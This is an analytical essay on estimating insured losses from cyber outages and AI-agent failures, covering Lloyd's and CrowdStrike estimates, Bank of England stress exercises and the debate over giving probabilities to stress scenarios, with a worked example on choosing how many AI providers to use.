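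A more recent scenario, published by Lloyd's (2023) with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, includes probabilities. It describes a cyber attack on a major payments system that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, an average over three levels of severity. Lloyd's gives each level a probability of occurring in the next five years, but also labels the levels as 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events, which is a different claim about how likely they are.

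| Severity | Loss | Stated probability | Frequency if the probability covers five years | Lloyd's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | $2.2 trillion | 3.32% | Once in about 150 years | 1 in 30 years |
| Severe | About $9 trillion (implied by the average) | 0.50% | Once in about 1,000 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Extreme | $16 trillion | 0.12% | Once in about 4,200 years | 1 in 1,000 years |

The same ambiguity affects the expected loss, which Lloyd's puts at $140 billion. The glossary in its *Research methodology* defines the probabilities over five years, which would make this $28 billion a year, but it also calls the expected loss the "average annual loss".

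Lloyd's based the probabilities on "several risk factors", but the methodology doesn't explain how the researchers turned these factors into probabilities. If the extreme attack had a probability of 1.2% instead of 0.12%, the expected loss would more than double, to about $310 billion, and no one could tell from experience which probability was right. Lloyd's values scenarios for encouraging creative thinking about plausible futures, not for accurate prediction.

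Later publications can also misstate what such numbers refer to. Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* describes the $3.5 trillion attack as a 1-in-30-year event, but Lloyd's gave that probability only to the lowest severity, with a loss of $2.2 trillion.

### What later incidents tested

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 allowed modellers to compare their scenarios with a real event. Some had only malicious attacks in their catalogues. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) describes how analysts at the reinsurance broker adapted the closest scenarios. They changed the affected software, the number of affected companies and the length of the outage, then removed costs that arise only in attacks, such as ransom payments. They estimated an insured loss of $300 million to $1 billion. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated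 $372 million to $1.4 billion.

This agreement is only moderately reassuring, because the analysts adjusted their scenarios after seeing the event. A year later, people in the industry told Insurance Insider US that the financial impact on insurers had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*).

The CrowdStrike outage provided evidence about the cost per affected company. Guy Carpenter estimated that it had reached less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. If a failure hit 40% of them and cost as much per company, insurers would lose at least $12–40 billion, compared with about $15.8 billion in annual cyber premiums. This scenario is better founded than one with an invented cost per company. However, the outage is little evidence of how often a failure will reach 40% of companies, and a failure on that scale might take longer to repair.

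Losses from short outages are also hard to scale up, because many policies pay only after a waiting period. With an eight-hour waiting period, a 12-hour outage has four insured hours and a three-day outage has 64, so an outage six times as long has 16 times as many insured hours.

On 20 October 2025, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services had an outage that reportedly lasted up to 12 hours. CyberCube's preliminary estimate of the insured loss was $38–581 million, a 15-fold range even after the event. CyberCube told Claims Journal (2025) that insurers had modelled and priced for outages of this type. Both ends of the range are well below the estimates in *Cloud Down* for a three-day outage, as we would expect for a shorter one. This only weakly supports the *Cloud Down* scenario, because it doesn't test what happens on the second or third day.

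Guy Carpenter calls such medium-sized events "Kitty Cats" and counted five between May 2023 and July 2024. Several in one year could cost insurers over 10% of their premiums, about as much as they expect to lose in one large catastrophe. The broker found that commercial models' estimates differ more for these events than for the rarest and largest. The closer estimates for the largest events may reflect shared assumptions that no claims data have yet contradicted, rather than greater accuracy.

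Estimated probabilities of large catastrophes have hardly been tested against experience. A presentation to the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019) put American insurers' total loss from cyber catastrophes in a 1-in-100 year at $14.6 billion. The chance of seven years without such a loss is 93% if this estimate is right, and 87% if losses of that size are twice as common.

### How insurers and supervisors treat AI agents

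For AI agents, insurers have mostly described kinds of loss without estimating their size. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published four scenarios: a payment fraud using deepfakes, a data breach, a defective AI output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, reports that each would involve different insurance policies, but that AXA XL did not specify which. As Hinton describes them, the scenarios include no probabilities or loss amounts.

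Such scenarios can still reveal gaps in cover and in record-keeping. S-RM's Joani Green warns that ordinary computer logs may not be enough to establish what happened in an AI incident. If companies don't keep records of the instructions their AI agents received and the actions those agents took, insurers will struggle to settle claims, and modellers will lose data they need to estimate how failures spread.

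Many insurers prefer to exclude AI risks, and Hinton reports that exclusions have spread faster outside cyber policies than inside them. An exclusion protects an insurer that cannot estimate a risk's probability, but leaves that risk with its customers. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) proposes four policy interventions to help the United States develop a robust AI insurance market.

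In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The warning is about what could happen, not how likely it is. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose significant risks, and they have legal reasons to disclose too many rather than too few. The filing also revealed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others without a fixed limit, so, unlike under a policy with a limit, the maximum loss depends entirely on what happens.

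The Bank of England has been especially active among financial supervisors. In April 2026 its deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was already using scenarios and simulations to study AI, with a focus on herding, where many traders make the same move at once.

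In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden (2026) urged authorities to "place higher likelihood" on disruption that hits many firms simultaneously. She did not quantify this likelihood or estimate the loss. She also mentioned that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, had begun a consultation that month on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly.

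By November the Bank of England considered cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, partly because recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. The summary of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives no estimate of the threat's probability or the loss it could cause.

The Bank's exercises are more specific than its warnings. In October an industry group simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider, and in December the authorities planned to practise coordinating their response to several AI incidents at once. The Bank will also include advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand and recover from disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

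An exercise of this kind can produce new evidence without assigning the scenario a probability. If a bank needs four days to restore payments after a simulated outage and its customers can manage for only two, it has found a weakness, however rare such outages are. Exercises can also reveal some behaviour under stress that ordinary data omit. Breeden describes earlier simulations in which financial firms made decisions over several rounds, learning between rounds what the others had done. The participants knew no real money was at stake, so they may have been calmer or more cooperative than they would be in a crisis.

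Experimenters can avoid part of this problem for AI agents by putting the agents themselves into a simulated market. The Bank is trying this with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, and the results may identify designs to avoid. Breeden notes that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, so the simulations model a market that doesn't yet exist.

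### Whether a scenario needs a probability

In *A coherent framework for stress testing*, the economist Jeremy Berkowitz objected that stress tests whose scenarios have no probabilities leave a bank with two sets of forecasts, one from its ordinary risk model and one from the stress test, and no guidance on how much the second matters. Suppose a bank's 1-in-100-year loss is $200 million under the ordinary model, and a stress scenario costs it $1 billion. The bank cannot tell from these numbers whether it should hold capital for the larger loss.

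Rebonato, Kainth and Melin point out in *Climate Scenario Analysis and Stress Testing for Investors* that analysts cannot build climate scenarios by resampling the past, because the damage has not happened yet. The same is true of systemic crises among AI agents. Experienced investors can often judge whether a stock market crash is plausible, but their experience doesn't help them judge new kinds of events.

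The best evidence for Rebonato's view is that investors guessed how likely scenarios were when they received them without probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deliberately gave none. Rebonato (2024), in *Investor climate scenarios need to be probability-aware*, reports that many investors treated all the scenarios as equally likely, or assumed that the two most extreme ones marked the limits of what could happen. Others took a scenario called "Middle of the Road" to be the most likely because of its name.

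Rebonato asks for rough probabilities, good enough to separate three kinds of outcome: those investors should worry about, those that are unlikely but plausible, and those as remote as a meteorite strike. He suggests basing them on surveys of economists and on limits to what is technically and fiscally possible. His earlier paper, *A financially justifiable and practically implementable approach to coherent stress testing* (Rebonato, 2019), used a Bayesian network, which breaks a scenario into steps and gives each step a probability that depends on the steps before it.

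An analyst might estimate a 5% chance per year of a long outage at an AI provider, a 20% chance that such an outage overloads the provider's competitors, and a 30% chance that the failure then spreads to payments. Multiplying these gives a 0.3% chance per year of the whole sequence. Splitting the estimate into steps makes the reasoning easier to criticise, and engineers can test some of the steps. But if each number could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 2.4%.

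John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, argue in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) that probabilities given for unique events often disguise ignorance. Probabilities suit dice and car accidents because these occur repeatedly under stable conditions, and without that basis, people who demand a number will get one that somebody made up. One of their examples is the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected hideout. President Obama's advisers gave estimates from 40% or less to 95% that bin Laden was there. Kay and King think these estimates did not help, because the president still had to decide without knowing. They recommend asking what is really going on and choosing actions that would work out tolerably in many different futures.

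*The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), a speech the economist Andrew Haldane wrote with Vasileios Madouros while at the Bank of England, supports part of this case. It argues for simple rules in bank regulation. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations for its flight, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Among about 100 large banks before the crisis of 2007–08, Haldane and Madouros found that a simple ratio of capital to total assets separated the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the official ratio, which weights each asset by its estimated risk.

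Their explanation is that a complex rule has more parameters to estimate, and with little data the errors can outweigh the benefit of the extra detail. The Basel Committee also cited complexity when it abandoned banks' own models of operational risk. But Haldane's argument is narrower than Kay and King's. He used data on bank failures to show that the simple rule worked, and no such data exist for AI agents. Simple rules can also have side effects. A ratio that treats all assets alike encourages banks to hold riskier assets, which earn more for the same capital.

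Supporters of probabilities have a strong reply to Kay and King. Anyone who spends money to prevent a disaster, or decides not to, acts as if its probability were above or below some level. Paying $1 million a year to avoid a loss of $100 million is worthwhile on average only if the loss has at least a 1% chance per year. Stating that level and discussing it is better than leaving it hidden. Kay and King could answer that knowing the level that would change a decision is different from claiming to know the probability. They could also point to the misreported 1-in-30-year figure as an example of readers treating a rough judgement as a fact.

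### One decision, with and without a probability

A company choosing how many AI providers to use would face this dispute. Suppose it would lose $100 million if all its agents stopped for a week. If only some stopped, the others could take over the most urgent work, so the loss would be proportional to the square of the share that stopped. Losing half the agents would cost $25 million. Each additional provider costs $0.5 million a year.

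Let p be the yearly chance that a given provider fails for a week, and assume that providers fail one at a time. With n equal providers, the company suffers a failure n times as often but loses only 1/n² as much each time. Its expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars, is therefore

100p/n + 0.5(n − 1).

| Providers | Loss if one fails | Yearly cost at p = 0.5% | Yearly cost at p = 2% | Yearly cost at p = 4% |
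|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $0.50 million | $2.00 million | $4.00 million |
| 2 | $25 million | $0.75 million | $1.50 million | $2.50 million |
| 3 | $11 million | $1.17 million | $1.67 million | $2.33 million |
| 4 | $6 million | $1.63 million | $2.00 million | $2.50 million |

An adviser who follows Rebonato would first ask which range p lies in. One provider is best if p is below 1%, two if it is between 1% and 3%, and three if it is between 3% and 6%. The adviser doesn't need a precise estimate, but can't get even a rough one from past outages. The cloud records in *Cloud Down* cover four providers over seven years, or at most 28 provider-years, and include no complete outage lasting a week. By the 3/T rule, p could be anywhere up to about 11%, so the adviser would have to rely on expert judgement to narrow the range.

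An adviser who follows Kay and King would instead ask how large a loss the company could survive. If the answer is $30 million, the cheapest safe arrangement is two providers, whatever p is. This is a better rule than minimising the worst outcome, which would lead the company to use seven providers because they give the lowest total cost, about $5 million, in a year when one provider fails. The company would then pay $3 million a year for the six extra providers even if such failures happened once in 10,000 years.

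The survival rule still depends on a judgement about likelihood. The company planned for a week without a provider, and might not have survived a month. By choosing a week, it judged a month too unlikely to prepare for. Rebonato describes this as excluding probabilities openly and then relying on them implicitly.

In this example, the two approaches can lead to much the same decision. For any p from zero to 6%, using two providers costs at most $0.5 million a year more than the best choice, while using a single provider could cost up to $3 million more. The company can therefore justify using two without settling on a value for p. It needs probabilities only to check that two providers are a good choice across the plausible range.

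An insurer cannot so easily avoid estimating p, the annual probability of the loss. To cover the $100 million loss of a company with one provider, it would need an average of $0.5 million a year if p is 0.5% and $4 million if p is 4%, and no single price is reasonable for both. Rebonato's argument is therefore strongest when someone has to set a price, and Kay and King's is strongest when someone has to set a limit and can afford a margin of safety.

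Either adviser could be badly wrong if both providers rent computers from the same cloud service. One outage there could stop all the agents and cost the company $100 million, even though it had paid for a second provider to keep its losses below $30 million. Before paying for a second provider, the company should find out what the two providers have in common.
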